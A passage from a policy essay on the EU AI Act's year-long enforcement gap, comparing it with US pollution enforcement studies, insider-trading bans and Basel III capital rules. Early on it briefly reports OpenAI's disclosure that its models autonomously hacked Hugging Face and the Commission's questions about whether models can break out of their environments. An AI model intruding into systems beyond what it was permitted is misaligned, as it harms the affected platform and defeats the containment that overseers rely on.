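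Other duties are harder to sort. If a developer notified the Commission of a very large model three months late, in January 2026, the breach ended with the notification. If it never notified the Commission, the Commission could say that the breach is continuing. A developer that skipped its risk assessment before a release might argue that it broke the rule once, on the day of the release. The Commission would probably answer that the duty to assess and reduce risks lasts as long as the model is on the market.

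If the Commission can't fine breaches that ended during the gap, a developer that started complying on 1 August 2026 owes nothing for the year before. Hiding an old breach is riskier, because the Commission can now ask for documents about the gap, and a misleading answer is a new offence under Article 101, whether or not the original breach can be fined.

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, may soon raise this question. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* quotes a trade body, the Digital SME Alliance, which called it "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the first autonomous intrusion on record came days before the Commission could fine anyone. If the Commission treats the intrusion as the breach, it will have to fine OpenAI for something that happened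 before it had the power to issue fines. Its case would be stronger if it could show that OpenAI's security or risk assessment still fell short in August, when that power took effect.

The Commission may be interested in what developers did during the gap. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's first requests to developers covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers testing, because it exempts research. A court could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether developers can be fined later for what they did during the gap.

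### Why firms have to see the penalty coming

Economists have asked more broadly how the law should treat people who acted before it changed. Louis Kaplow, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), argued that governments should usually not protect firms from losses when the law changes. A firm that builds a factory already bears the risk that demand will fall, so it tries to predict demand. If it also bears the risk of stricter laws, it has a reason to predict and prepare for those too. Compensation and grandfathering weaken that reason, and so would a promise never to punish breaches from the gap.

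Steven Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) argues for exempting some past behaviour from new rules. A firm that has already spent money meeting an old standard may find it more expensive to change than a firm starting from scratch, and the extra safety may not be worth that cost. This could justify giving models from before August 2025 more time. The argument is weak for a model released in the gap, because its developer already knew the duties.

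A look-back penalty can influence firms only if they think it possible when they choose whether to comply. Let q be the chance, as a firm sees it, that the regulator can and will punish breaches from the gap. For a breach that the firm plans to end before enforcement begins, the condition for complying becomes

c < q·pF / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here p is now the chance of a fine if the regulator does pursue such breaches, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. The invented developer with a 10% discount rate weighed a cost of €8 million against an expected penalty of €11.3 million. It would now comply only if it thought the chance of look-back penalties was about 71% or more.

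If complying cost only €500,000 and the possible fine stayed the same, a 5% chance of being fined would be enough to make complying worthwhile. The dispute over Article 101 should therefore have weakened developers' incentive to run expensive tests more than their incentive to fill in a form, unless they expected the fine for a missing form to be very small.

A penalty cannot change the conduct it punishes if nobody expected it at the time. If developers assumed in 2025 that they were safe from fines, and the Court of Justice upheld look-back penalties in 2030, the ruling could not change whether they had tested a model five years earlier. It could still make firms more careful during the next gap. But a regulator may see little point in paying for years of litigation to achieve this, and firms that anticipate its reluctance will lower their estimate of q.

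### Superfund: paying for old waste

The US Superfund law of 1980 is weak support for retroactive fines in Europe. It can make companies pay to clean up hazardous waste they dumped decades earlier, even if the dumping was legal and they took reasonable care. Federal courts have upheld this, including after *Landgraf*, because they found that Congress clearly meant to cover old waste. Courts also treat the payments as a way to share cleanup costs, whereas a fine under the AI Act is a punishment.

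Superfund is more useful as evidence about incentives. It could not have made a company more careful in 1965 unless the company somehow anticipated the law, which Congress passed fifteen years later. Any effect on dumping had to come later, once companies knew that careless disposal could bring a large bill. That effect is hard to measure because the government introduced stricter rules for handling waste at about the same time.

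In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge some parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with others, and found that the ruling raised the protected group's toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. These subsidiaries seem to have polluted more because they invested less in pollution control, not because they produced more. This suggests that the threat of a clean-up bill restrains companies, even though the bill may arrive years after the pollution. Unlike AI developers in the gap, though, these companies had seen courts impose such bills for well over a decade.

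### The lawsuits over old power plants

In a second American example, firms reacted when they suddenly risked punishment for old breaches. The Clean Air Act set strict limits for new power plants but exempted existing ones until their owners modified them in a way that significantly increased pollution. Owners had to report major modifications so that regulators could decide whether the strict limits applied, a process called New Source Review. Many owners kept old plants running for decades, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did little to check whether they were rebuilding the plants.

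According to *Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007), the industry had little reason to worry before 1998, as the court had largely sided with it in the one prominent case until then. In July 1998 the EPA signalled that it would take a harder line, and by October the trade press was reporting that the agency had asked boiler manufacturers for records of old modifications. The first lawsuits came in November 1999. By the end of 2000 the EPA had taken action over 46 plants, citing modifications as far back as 1979.

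The EPA had powers all along but rarely used them, so this was not strictly an enforcement gap. An owner that lost could face fines of up to $25,000 a day, and might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on pollution controls or close the plant. One company, Cinergy, agreed to install equipment worth $1.4 billion and pay $8.5 million in fines.

Keohane and colleagues first used data on 249 coal-fired plants to estimate how likely the EPA was to sue over each one. The risk was higher for plants that were older, had large past increases in emissions or heavy investment, or had large owners. They then tracked monthly sulphur dioxide emissions at about 100 of the oldest and dirtiest plants from 1996 to 2000. They compared how much emissions changed from October 1998, when the threat of lawsuits became widely known, at plants with a higher and a lower risk of being sued.

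Before the EPA sued, emissions fell by about 10% more at plants whose risk of a lawsuit was 28 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. The estimated fall was 33% for a plant almost certain to face a lawsuit. Most plants faced a small risk (the median was 7%), so the average plant cut its emissions by only a few per cent. Once the EPA had sued over a plant, its emissions were about 18% below their level before the threat.

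The researchers repeated the analysis as if the threat had begun in January 1997 or January 1998 and found no significant effect for either date, so the fall in emissions probably didn't just continue an earlier trend. Part of the fall came from burning coal with less sulphur, which owners could do quickly. They also had good reason to hurry, because plants that cut their emissions at the last minute were less likely to face a lawsuit.

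The owners could not undo modifications from the 1980s, and burning cleaner coal in 1999 did not make unreported ones legal. They burned it to avoid attracting the EPA's attention. The study is therefore good evidence that firms respond to a threat before the first penalty, but not that look-back penalties prevent the original breach. If the EPA's allegations were right, the owners of dozens of plants had spent years breaking a rule that carried heavy fines, apparently because they didn't expect to pay them.

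The time limit on suing also protected some of those owners. US law generally gives the government five years to seek a civil fine. In *United States v. Midwest Generation* (2013), a federal appeals court considered plants that their former owner had modified in the 1990s without the required permits. The government argued that the breach continued for as long as the plants ran. The court held that the breach was complete once the work began, so the government had sued too late.

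## What did polluters do when enforcement was suspended or still to come?

The power plant owners of 1998 cut their emissions when the EPA began to threaten lawsuits. Twice since then, the chance of a penalty has suddenly fallen for American polluters while the law stayed the same. In the winter of 2018–19, a government shutdown sent the EPA's inspectors home for a month. In the spring of 2020, the agency announced that it would overlook some breaches during the pandemic. The EPA kept its legal powers both times, so neither case was strictly an enforcement gap, but both suggest how firms treat a duty when a penalty becomes less likely.

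The main studies of these events use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in a group that an event affected, then subtract the change in a group that it affected less or not at all. The difference is the effect of the event, as long as the two groups would have changed by the same amount without it.

### The EPA's pandemic policy

In a memo of 26 March 2020, *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program*, the EPA's head of enforcement, Susan Bodine, told businesses that the agency did not "expect to seek penalties" from firms that failed to carry out routine monitoring, testing, training or reporting because of the pandemic (Bodine, 2020). The EPA had to agree that the pandemic was the cause, and the firm had to be able to document it. Limits on pollution itself stayed in force. If a firm exceeded them, the EPA promised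 only to consider the pandemic when deciding how to respond. The leniency did not cover crimes or accidental spills.

The memo largely ruled out penalising firms later for the breaches it covered. It applied to conduct from 13 March, two weeks before the memo's date, until 31 August, and the EPA promised to honour it for that period even after the policy ended. Firms would not usually have to make up missed monthly measurements.

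Formally, the EPA excused missing measurements but not extra pollution. But the agency learns of much excess pollution from firms' own measurements. The economist Claudia Persico explained in Kowalski's *Wheeler dismisses study claiming EPA role in elevated air pollution, COVID-19 cases* that companies report partly because failing to report brings its own penalty. A firm that can skip a report without a fine also has less to fear from whatever the report would have revealed.

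Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, tested whether pollution rose as a result of the EPA's announcement. They compared counties that had six or more sites on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of sites that release dangerous chemicals, with counties that had one to five. Their data were daily readings from air monitors between 24 February and 25 April 2020. After the announcement, fine particulates (tiny airborne particles that can enter the lungs) rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre in the counties with six or more sites, relative to the others.

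The researchers' estimates of this rise range from 9% to 14%. The first draft gives it as 9% in one place and 12% in others. The slides for a July talk, Persico and Johnson's *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (2020), put it at 13%, along with increases of 15% in coarser particulates and 5% in ozone. By September the figure for fine particulates was 14%, according to Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID*. The estimated effect on Covid-19 deaths, the researchers' main interest, changed more, falling from 19% in July to 10% in September.

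### The EPA's objections

The EPA rejected the study. The agency's head, Andrew Wheeler, said that the policy "did not allow for any increase in emissions at all", as Reilly (2020) reported in *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*. A spokesperson told Grist that the research offered "no support" for blaming the policy. In a letter to Congress, Bodine (2020) wrote that enforcement had continued, with 275 new civil actions between mid-March and late June, and that firms had to prove that the pandemic had caused a breach.

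Wheeler's objection is about what the policy permitted, but Persico and Johnson studied what firms did. Bodine's figures are more relevant, since a firm that knew of those 275 actions had reason to stay careful. But she doesn't say how many of them were for breaches during the pandemic months, and civil cases can take a long time to prepare, so some may have been for earlier breaches.

Reviewers at the first journal to consider the study suggested that factories might have polluted more because the staff who ran their pollution controls were ill. Persico responded by dropping every county that had reported Covid-19 cases before the policy began, and found a similar rise in pollution in the rest. The revised paper also reports no major differences in pollution between the two groups of counties in March of 2017, 2018 and 2019. Pollution rose most in counties with more factories that the EPA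 had already labelled "high priority violators", which is consistent with firms taking advantage of the policy. The *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* published the study in 2021.

These checks make illness a less likely explanation, but a factory with healthy staff could still have struggled to get spare parts or contractor visits. The first draft also adjusted its pollution estimate for lockdowns and people's movements but apparently not for the weather, which can change particulate levels a lot from week to week.

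State inspections fell at the same time. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly During Coronavirus* (2021) found that state and local agencies carry out 98.5% of checks on air pollution. Between April and June 2020, they made 16% fewer checks than usual at large facilities. Georgia stopped visiting sites from mid-March until the end of May. Many states also adopted their own lenient policies (Evans, Grant and colleagues, *Enforcement Discretion Policies in the United States during the COVID-19 Public Health Crisis*, 2022).

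It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise was due to the EPA's memo. This matters a lot for judging the EPA but less for understanding how firms respond to weaker enforcement, because absent state inspectors and a lenient federal memo both lower the expected penalty. A bigger difficulty is that the pandemic made compliance more expensive in the same month that the expected penalty fell, and the study can't fully separate the two effects.

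### Fewer tests and missing reports

Firms also measured their pollution less. *More Permission to Pollute*, by Nost, Breseman and colleagues, counts the tests and reports in the EPA's public database. In March and April 2020, facilities carried out about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests than in the same months of 2019, a drop of 40%. Testing had been declining since 2016, but the 2020 count was well below the average for the previous three springs.

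The records on water pollution are more ambiguous. Bodine told Congress that only about 300 of 49,600 permit holders had used the special code for reports missed because of Covid-19, and concluded that routine reporting had barely suffered. Nost and colleagues found 325 facilities that used the code in March and April, but another 16,550 that filed late or not at all. They argue that industry took advantage of the policy without formally using it. But late and missing reports were common long before the pandemic. The number in spring 2020 was higher than in two of the previous three springs and lower than in the third. Many of these facilities may therefore have filed late or not at all even without the policy.

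Spill reports also fell. Sathananthan's analysis for the environmental group SkyTruth, *EPA's temporary suspension of environmental enforcement seems to have reduced pollution reporting*, compared reports to a national hotline during the policy with the average for the same months of 2019 and 2021. The total was about 1,500 lower, or 14%. Sathananthan attributes the drop to the policy, but the EPA had expressly kept the duty to report spills. Firms might have misunderstood the memo, or there might have been fewer spills because the economy had slowed. About 45% of reports named no responsible company, both during the policy and outside it. Sathananthan thinks most of these came from passers-by. If so, reports from companies and from the public fell by similar proportions, which would be surprising if the policy had mainly stopped companies from reporting.

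The fall in smokestack tests is the best evidence here that polluters neglect duties to measure and report when penalties become less likely. But testers often have to travel to a plant, and many couldn't for part of the spring, which may explain some of the fall.

### The month without federal inspectors

The government shutdown of 2018–19 offers a cleaner comparison because there was no pandemic. The EPA had enough money to operate for the first week, then sent most of its staff home from 29 December to 27 January. Fewer than 1,000 of its 14,000 employees kept working. All pollution limits remained in force.

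In *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation*, an early draft of their study, Zhang, Li and Khanna (2020) examined 204 power plants that burned only coal. For sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, they used daily data from sensors inside the smokestacks. Because most plants had no such sensors for particulates, the researchers used satellite measurements of haze within three kilometres of each plant. The shutdown affected all the plants at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers instead compared each plant's change in pollution between the autumn and the shutdown weeks with its change between the same dates in the previous five years.

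Haze around the plants was 15% to 20% higher than it would otherwise have been, but sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably increase. The published version, Zhang, Li and Khanna's *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance* (2025), reaches the same conclusions.

The researchers conclude in the draft that plants temporarily turned off or turned down the equipment that catches particulates. Switching to dirtier coal would have raised carbon dioxide emissions for the same amount of heat, and starting up old, inefficient units would have produced less electricity from the same fuel, but the researchers found neither change. The difference disappeared when inspectors returned and did not come back in the following eight weeks.

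Inspectors were absent for both gases as well as for particulates, but sensors kept recording the gases. A plant that released too much sulphur dioxide on 10 January would have left evidence for the EPA to find in February. For the gases, the shutdown therefore lengthened the wait for a penalty (t in the earlier formula) by a few weeks at most and hardly changed the chance of one (p). A plant that released too many particulates left little evidence once the smoke had blown away, so its p fell sharply. Plants seem to have polluted more when a breach could no longer be proved, but not when the penalty was only delayed.

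The researchers had haze readings for only about a fifth of the days with sensor data, because clouds and snow often block the satellite's view in winter. If something else made the air near power plants unusually hazy that January, their method would attribute that haze to the shutdown. They looked for a nationwide event of this kind and found none. They also repeated the analysis with various false, earlier start dates for the shutdown and found no effect for any of them.

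The size of the effect is also surprising, because state inspectors do nearly all the routine checks and keep working during a federal shutdown. Haze near a plant also comes from traffic and other sources, so if the estimate is right, the plants' own emissions must have risen by more than 15% to 20%. Perhaps plant managers fear the EPA far more than its small share of inspections would suggest, since it can bring large federal cases. Otherwise, the estimate may be too high. The contrast between particulates and the two gases is harder to dismiss than the exact percentage.

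In Penn State's *Power plants may emit more pollution during government shutdowns*, Zhang recommends that governments "minimize enforcement gaps and expand continuous emission monitoring". In 2024, the EPA had decided to make coal plants monitor particulates continuously instead of testing their smokestacks every quarter. In April 2025, a presidential proclamation exempted 47 companies from the new requirements for two years.

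### Mercury controls before the deadline

Other firms have prepared for penalties before they began. In December 2011, the EPA issued its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which limited the mercury and other poisons that coal and oil power plants could release. Plants had until April 2015 to comply, and states could allow an extra year to install equipment. The duty and the penalties started together, so there was no enforcement gap, but for more than three years owners had to decide how much to spend preparing for a rule that might not survive.

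Several states and companies sued to stop the rule. An appeals court upheld it in April 2014, but in June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered costs before deciding to regulate. The EPA had estimated those costs at $9.6 billion a year. By the time of the ruling, ten weeks after the first deadline, most plants had already complied or closed, or were well on the way to doing so.

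Owners who needed scrubbers could not wait for the ruling, because these large installations, which remove acidic gases and some mercury from smoke, can take about three years to design and build. To have one by April 2015, an owner had to commit in early 2012, before any court had considered the rule. Equipment that catches mercury by blowing powdered carbon into the smoke is much cheaper and takes roughly a year, so its buyers could wait longer, and many did. The US Energy Information Administration counted 87 gigawatts of coal plants that installed pollution controls between January 2015 and April 2016, more than a quarter of the country's coal capacity. Many owners finished just in time, though they may have started long before.

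The rule was only partly responsible. By the same office's count, about 64% of coal capacity already had suitable equipment at the end of 2012, often because of state laws on mercury or older federal rules on other pollutants. Because natural gas was cheap, some owners also closed old plants that they might otherwise have upgraded.

An owner who had counted on the Supreme Court to rule against the EPA would have been right but gained little. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court without striking down the limits, and the appeals court left them in force while the EPA reconsidered the costs. Most plants also had to monitor their mercury emissions, so an owner who ignored the deadline would have built up a record of breaches, each carrying a penalty of up to $37,500 a day. A year of penalties for one breach could reach nearly $14 million, which is more than the price of many carbon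 systems but much less than that of a large scrubber. A court could also order a plant to stop running.

Complying was easier for many power companies than it would be for an AI developer. Regulated utilities can usually recover the cost of required equipment from their customers and earn a return on it. Once they had spent the money, they also had a reason to defend the rule. In 2018, when the EPA was reconsidering it, utility groups asked the agency to keep the standards, noting that their members had spent more than $18 billion to meet them. Owners of existing plants also could not avoid the rule by acting early, unlike truck operators, who have bought vehicles with older engines just before new standards began.

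### From smokestacks to AI models

A coal plant can turn down its pollution controls on Saturday and turn them up again when the inspectors return. Few of an AI developer's duties can be dropped and resumed this easily. If a developer dismisses its safety testers for a year, it may need months to replace them. If it deletes a published training-data summary, copyright holders will notice. Security is harder to classify, because a company can relax its access rules in an afternoon but can't rebuild a secure system as quickly.

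| Duty under the AI Act | Can a developer cut back within days? | What would a breach during the gap leave behind? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a training-data summary | Not unnoticed, once it is public | A missing page that anyone can spot |
| Notify the Commission of a very large model | No, it is a single act | A late or missing entry in the Commission's files |
| Test a model and reduce its risks | Yes, by testing each new model less | Internal records, if the developer kept any |
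| Keep the model secure | Partly | Internal logs, or a leak |

The third duty most resembles the particulates. For each release, a developer decides how many days to test, how much computing power testers get and how serious a problem must be to delay the launch. It can be lenient with one model and strict with the next, and outsiders may never know. If AI developers behaved like the coal plants, their testing would have become shorter or shallower during the gap, while their public documents stayed in good order.

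Records would limit this, because the Commission can now ask for documents from the period before enforcement began. A developer with dated test results is therefore in roughly the same position as a plant with a sensor in its smokestack. But the sensor records a breach automatically, whereas the developer chooses which tests to run and writes up the results itself. If a test report is missing, the Commission would have trouble telling whether the developer ran no test or kept poor records.

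The American cases also differ from the EU's gap in the firms' prior experience. The coal plants had dealt with inspectors for decades and already owned and ran their pollution controls. When enforcement lapsed, they could save only a month's running costs. A developer that had never faced an AI regulator could also put off hiring staff and building systems, so it had more to gain by waiting. But it had known since 2024 when enforcement would begin. For work that takes a year or more, it was closer to the position of a power company planning a scrubber in 2012 than to that of a plant manager whose inspections had stopped unexpectedly.

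Several frontier developers were already testing their models for dangerous abilities before August 2025, under safety policies they had written themselves. They could have cut back this testing when they learned that nobody could fine them for another year, but they may have had less reason to do so because no regulator had made them start.

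## What happened in finance when rules came before enforcement?

Many countries banned insider trading years before they prosecuted anyone for it. Insider trading means buying or selling shares based on important information that the public doesn't yet have, such as news of a coming takeover. The US banned it in 1934 and brought its first federal case in 1961. Sweden brought its first case 19 years after its ban, and Malaysia 23 years after.

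Bhattacharya and Daouk (2002), in *The World Price of Insider Trading*, used the delay between a country's insider trading ban and its first prosecution to study whether a ban has any effect before it is enforced. They wrote to the stock exchanges and national regulators of all 103 countries that had a stock market at the end of 1998, and every country answered. They found that 87 countries had a ban, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Among those 38, the median delay between the law and the first case was five years. Before 1990, 34 countries had a ban and nine had prosecuted anyone.

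Most of these waits were probably not enforcement gaps in the strict sense, because the authorities could have brought a case and didn't. Bhattacharya and Daouk quote two lawyers who blamed a heavy burden of proof in some countries and a lack of political will in others. Still, people tempted to trade on inside information were in much the same position as developers under the AI Act in 2025, because the law forbade something that nobody had yet been punished for.

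### What the first prosecution changed

Bhattacharya and Daouk looked for the effect in the cost of equity, the return that investors require before they will buy a company's shares. Investors who require 10% a year will pay €100 for a share that they expect to earn €10 a year forever. If they require 12%, they will pay only €83, and the company must sell a fifth more shares to raise the same money. Investors who suspect that insiders are cheating them should require a higher return, so a ban that reassures them should lower the cost of equity.

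Nobody can observe this return directly, so the researchers estimated it in four ways. They used monthly data on 55 countries from 1969 to 1998 to measure average share returns and risk-adjusted returns. For 38 countries, they added the dividend yield to dividend growth. Finally, they used bankers' ratings of the creditworthiness of 97 countries, because earlier research had linked these ratings to share returns. The results in the table allow for the opening of stock markets to foreign investors, except those for risk-adjusted returns, which come from the simpler comparison of laws.

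| Estimate based on | After the ban | After the first prosecution |
|---|---|---|
| Average share returns | No significant change | Down about 7 percentage points a year |
| Returns adjusted for risk | No significant change | Down about 7 points |
| Dividends | No significant change | Down about 6 points |
| Bankers' credit ratings | No significant change | Down about 0.3 points |

A fall of 7 points would be enormous in a rich country, but most of the countries in the sample were emerging markets, where shares returned 18% to 28% a year. When the researchers separated the two groups, they found that the fall came mainly from the emerging markets. They argue that a first prosecution matters, however half-hearted, because investors learn from it that another could follow. In the earlier formula, this raises p from almost zero.

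The researchers were cautious about their results. A government may start prosecuting because the cost of equity has risen too high, and that cost might have fallen even without a prosecution. They were also puzzled that credit ratings improved, since a trial for insider trading has no obvious bearing on whether a country repays its debts. They suspected that something else, such as a country's growing appeal to outside investors, led to both the prosecutions and the better ratings. A second statistical method, which doesn't assume that countries move independently, confirmed the results for risk-adjusted returns and credit ratings but not for raw returns or dividends. In *When No Law is Better than a Good Law*, Bhattacharya and Daouk (2009) reanalyzed the data, correcting for governments' motives, and judged unenforced bans in emerging markets more harshly.

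Trading volumes give less support to the claim that a ban does nothing by itself. Relative to the value of the market, trading was about 33% higher after a ban and 55% higher after a first prosecution. But the researchers calculated the two figures separately, so the 33% figure includes years in which some countries had already begun to prosecute.

*Insider Trading Laws and Stock Price Informativeness*, a study of 48 countries up to 2003, also links the first enforcement of insider trading laws to a lower cost of equity in emerging markets. It found that share prices reflected more information about individual companies after the first enforcement, but only in developed markets. Levine (2015) found that when countries enforced their insider trading bans, patenting rose and companies in innovative industries sold more new shares.

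For *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer asked a lawyer in each of 49 countries to describe the rules for selling new shares to the public. They found little evidence that public enforcement helps stock markets, but strong evidence that markets benefit from laws that make companies disclose information and make it easier for investors to sue. However, they measured what regulators were allowed to do. In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009), Howell Jackson and Mark Roe measured regulators' staff and budgets instead, and found that public enforcement did matter. Legal powers may therefore do little for a market unless regulators have the money to use them.

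### Did insiders behave better?

Share prices are only indirect evidence of what insiders do, because they reflect what investors think of insiders. Mexico banned insider trading in 1975 but had not prosecuted anyone for it by 1999. A separate study by Bhattacharya, Daouk and two colleagues found that the ban alone had not deterred insiders there.

Insiders do seem to hold back where penalties are real. *Insider Trading, Informativeness, and Price Efficiency Around the World* (2019) reports that, across 44 countries, insiders trade less before earnings announcements if their country actively enforces its rules. In *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, Pagnotta (2023) examined 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). When expected penalties rose, illegal insiders traded less aggressively and concentrated on the most valuable tips. Because the study includes only people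 the SEC investigated, it can't show how many others stopped altogether, but it suggests that a higher expected penalty first deters the least profitable breaches.

### Accounting rules with and without new inspectors

In 2005 the EU made most listed companies prepare their accounts under International Financial Reporting Standards, a common rulebook that many other countries also adopted. EU law required governments to ensure compliance but didn't specify how. Some created new agencies or began to check companies' accounts unprompted, while others changed little. Researchers could therefore compare countries where the new duty came with stricter enforcement to countries where it didn't.

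*Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) used quarterly data on companies in 56 countries between 2001 and 2009 to measure liquidity, or how cheaply and easily investors can trade a share. Its main measure was the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which investors can buy a share and the lower price at which they can sell it. A typical spread was about 1% of the share price. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that the other side knows more than they do, so a narrower spread suggests that investors trust the published accounts. The paper combined the spread with three other measures: the share of days on which the price didn't move, how far trades pushed the price, and an estimate of total trading costs.

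Across all the countries that adopted the standards, liquidity hardly changed. It improved significantly in only five: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, which had all tightened enforcement at the same time. (Norway isn't in the EU but follows its capital-market rules.) Liquidity there rose by 18% to 23%, which saved investors about 0.1% to 0.2% of the average company's market value each year. It didn't change significantly in the rest of the EU.

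Other well-regulated countries adopted the standards without tightening enforcement, and their gains were always significantly smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that the good regulators the five countries already had don't explain the result on their own. Trading also became easier in the shares of companies that had voluntarily switched to the new standards before 2005, even though the rulebook didn't change for them, and again only in the EU countries with tighter enforcement.

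Sweden, Hong Kong and Turkey are the closest parallels to the EU's year of unenforced AI duties, because all three made the standards compulsory before strengthening enforcement. Japan strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting the standards. Christensen and colleagues found that liquidity improved around the time countries tightened enforcement, whether or not the standards were already in place.

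Companies in these countries already had to publish accounts under older national rules, some of them very similar to the new standards, so the new standards required less change than the AI Act does. The researchers also warn that governments may have reformed other things at the same time, such as the rules for auditors. Barth and Israeli (2013) discuss the study in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement* and read the same evidence as a sign that both the standards and the enforcement mattered.

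Liquidity improved when companies first published accounts that the strengthened regulators could check. Unlike with insider trading, investors didn't wait for a penalty, perhaps because regulators check accounts routinely and every company could expect it. Insider trading is secret, and only a court case proves that anyone is looking for it. If AI developers react as companies did to the accounting inspectors, the start of the Commission's powers in August 2026 should matter more than its first fine.

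### The same law under strong and weak regulators

Two other EU laws, one on market abuse and one on what listed companies must disclose, took effect at different times in different countries, often because some parliaments were slower than others. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016) used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the laws from whatever else was happening in markets.

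Liquidity improved as the laws took effect. Leuz (2011), summarizing the research, reports that the cost of capital also fell, though this result was less robust because investors can adjust the return they require as soon as they expect a law. The laws mainly tightened enforcement of existing duties, so the study provides little evidence that a duty alone will work.

Countries with a history of good regulation gained the most from the common laws. Stricter implementation also helped, but mostly in countries that already had good rules and well-staffed regulators. Christensen and colleagues found that the laws left countries with weaker regulation further behind. Leuz suggests this is because whatever kept a country from enforcing its old rules is probably still there when the new ones arrive.

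The AI Office had no such history when its duties began. Developers could only guess how it would act from the record of the wider Commission, which has fined large technology companies heavily in competition cases.

### The banks that didn't wait

The best counterexample comes from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators from the main economies agreed a set of common rules, called Basel III, through the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee published the rules in December 2010 and gave banks until January 2019 to comply in full, but large banks met the main requirement about five years early.

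That requirement concerns capital, the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the final rules, a bank needs high-quality capital worth 7% of its assets, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones. The largest global banks need up to 2.5 percentage points more. The Committee collected figures from about a hundred large international banks and calculated what their capital ratios would have been if the final rules had already applied.

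| Date | Minimum in the Basel timetable | Average ratio under the final rules | Capital still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | None yet | 5.7% | €577 billion |
| June 2011 | None yet | 7.1% | €486 billion |
| June 2012 | None yet | 8.5% | €208 billion |
| December 2013 | 3.5% | 10.2% | €15 billion |
| June 2014 | 4% | 10.8% | €4 billion |

The last column adds up the shortfalls of all the banks below the final standard. From 2011 it includes the extra capital for the largest banks, so the true improvement since 2009 was greater than the column shows. The early compliance is more striking because this was, in the terms used for AI laws, a postponed duty and not an enforcement gap, since a bank with a 5% capital ratio in 2013 broke no Basel rule.

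Banks also complied early with a new liquidity rule, which requires them to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Committee asked for 60% of the full amount from January 2015 and 100% from 2019. In June 2014 the large banks already averaged 121%, and about four in five of all the banks surveyed had reached 100%. Some of this early compliance was due to luck or successful lobbying, because the Committee had loosened the rule in January 2013 by letting more kinds of assets count. A bank that had rushed to meet the original version therefore held more of these assets than the revised rule required.

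Banks hurried partly because of investors. Banks borrow constantly, and in 2008 many had discovered how quickly lenders could stop lending. Once the final rules were public, analysts could work out each bank's "fully loaded" ratio, which excluded all transitional relief. Banks began to publish this figure themselves. A bank that gave only the more flattering transitional ratio risked looking as if it had something to hide. In May 2014 Deutsche Bank announced that it would sell about €8 billion of new shares, enough to raise its fully loaded ratio from 9.5% to nearly 12%, even though it was already comfortably above the minimum then in force.

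Rating agencies added to the pressure. They grade the safety of banks' debt, and a lower grade makes borrowing more expensive. Standard & Poor's had used its own measure of bank capital since 2009, and the official timetable did not exempt weak banks from it. The distant deadline hardly mattered because complying early brought a large and immediate benefit (b in the earlier formula) through cheaper funding.

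But bank supervisors were also pressing banks to raise their capital. In March 2013 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called for the major British banks to reach a capital ratio of 7% by the end of that year, after adjustments that made the target harder to meet. The Federal Reserve could block dividends if a stress test showed that a bank's capital would fall too low, and in 2012 it rejected Citigroup's plan to return more money to shareholders. European supervisors had ordered dozens of banks to strengthen their capital by June 2012. It is impossible to say how much of the shortfall banks would have made up without these demands. The episode is therefore good evidence that firms can act years before a deadline, but much weaker evidence that they do so without pressure from a regulator.

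The ratios also make the banks look slightly better capitalized than they were. Large banks could use their own models to decide how risky their assets were. When the Basel Committee gave several of them the same hypothetical loans in 2013, their estimates varied enough to move a 10% capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction. But modelling alone can't explain a fall in the shortfall from €577 billion to €4 billion. Benjamin Cohen of the Bank for International Settlements found in 2013 that large banks had raised their ratios mainly by keeping profits instead of paying them out.

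### What separates the banks from the insiders

Three differences seem to explain why banks complied early while insiders carried on as before: whether outsiders could see who complied, whether they rewarded compliance, and whether a supervisor already had other powers over the firm.

| Case | Can outsiders see compliance? | Do they reward the firm or person that complies? | Does a supervisor have other powers? |
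|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading bans before the first case | No | Hardly | Varies, often weak |
| New accounting standards without stricter enforcement | They see the accounts but can't check them | Only if they trust the accounts | Usually some |
| Basel III before the deadline | Mostly, through published ratios | Yes, with cheaper funding | Yes, extensive |

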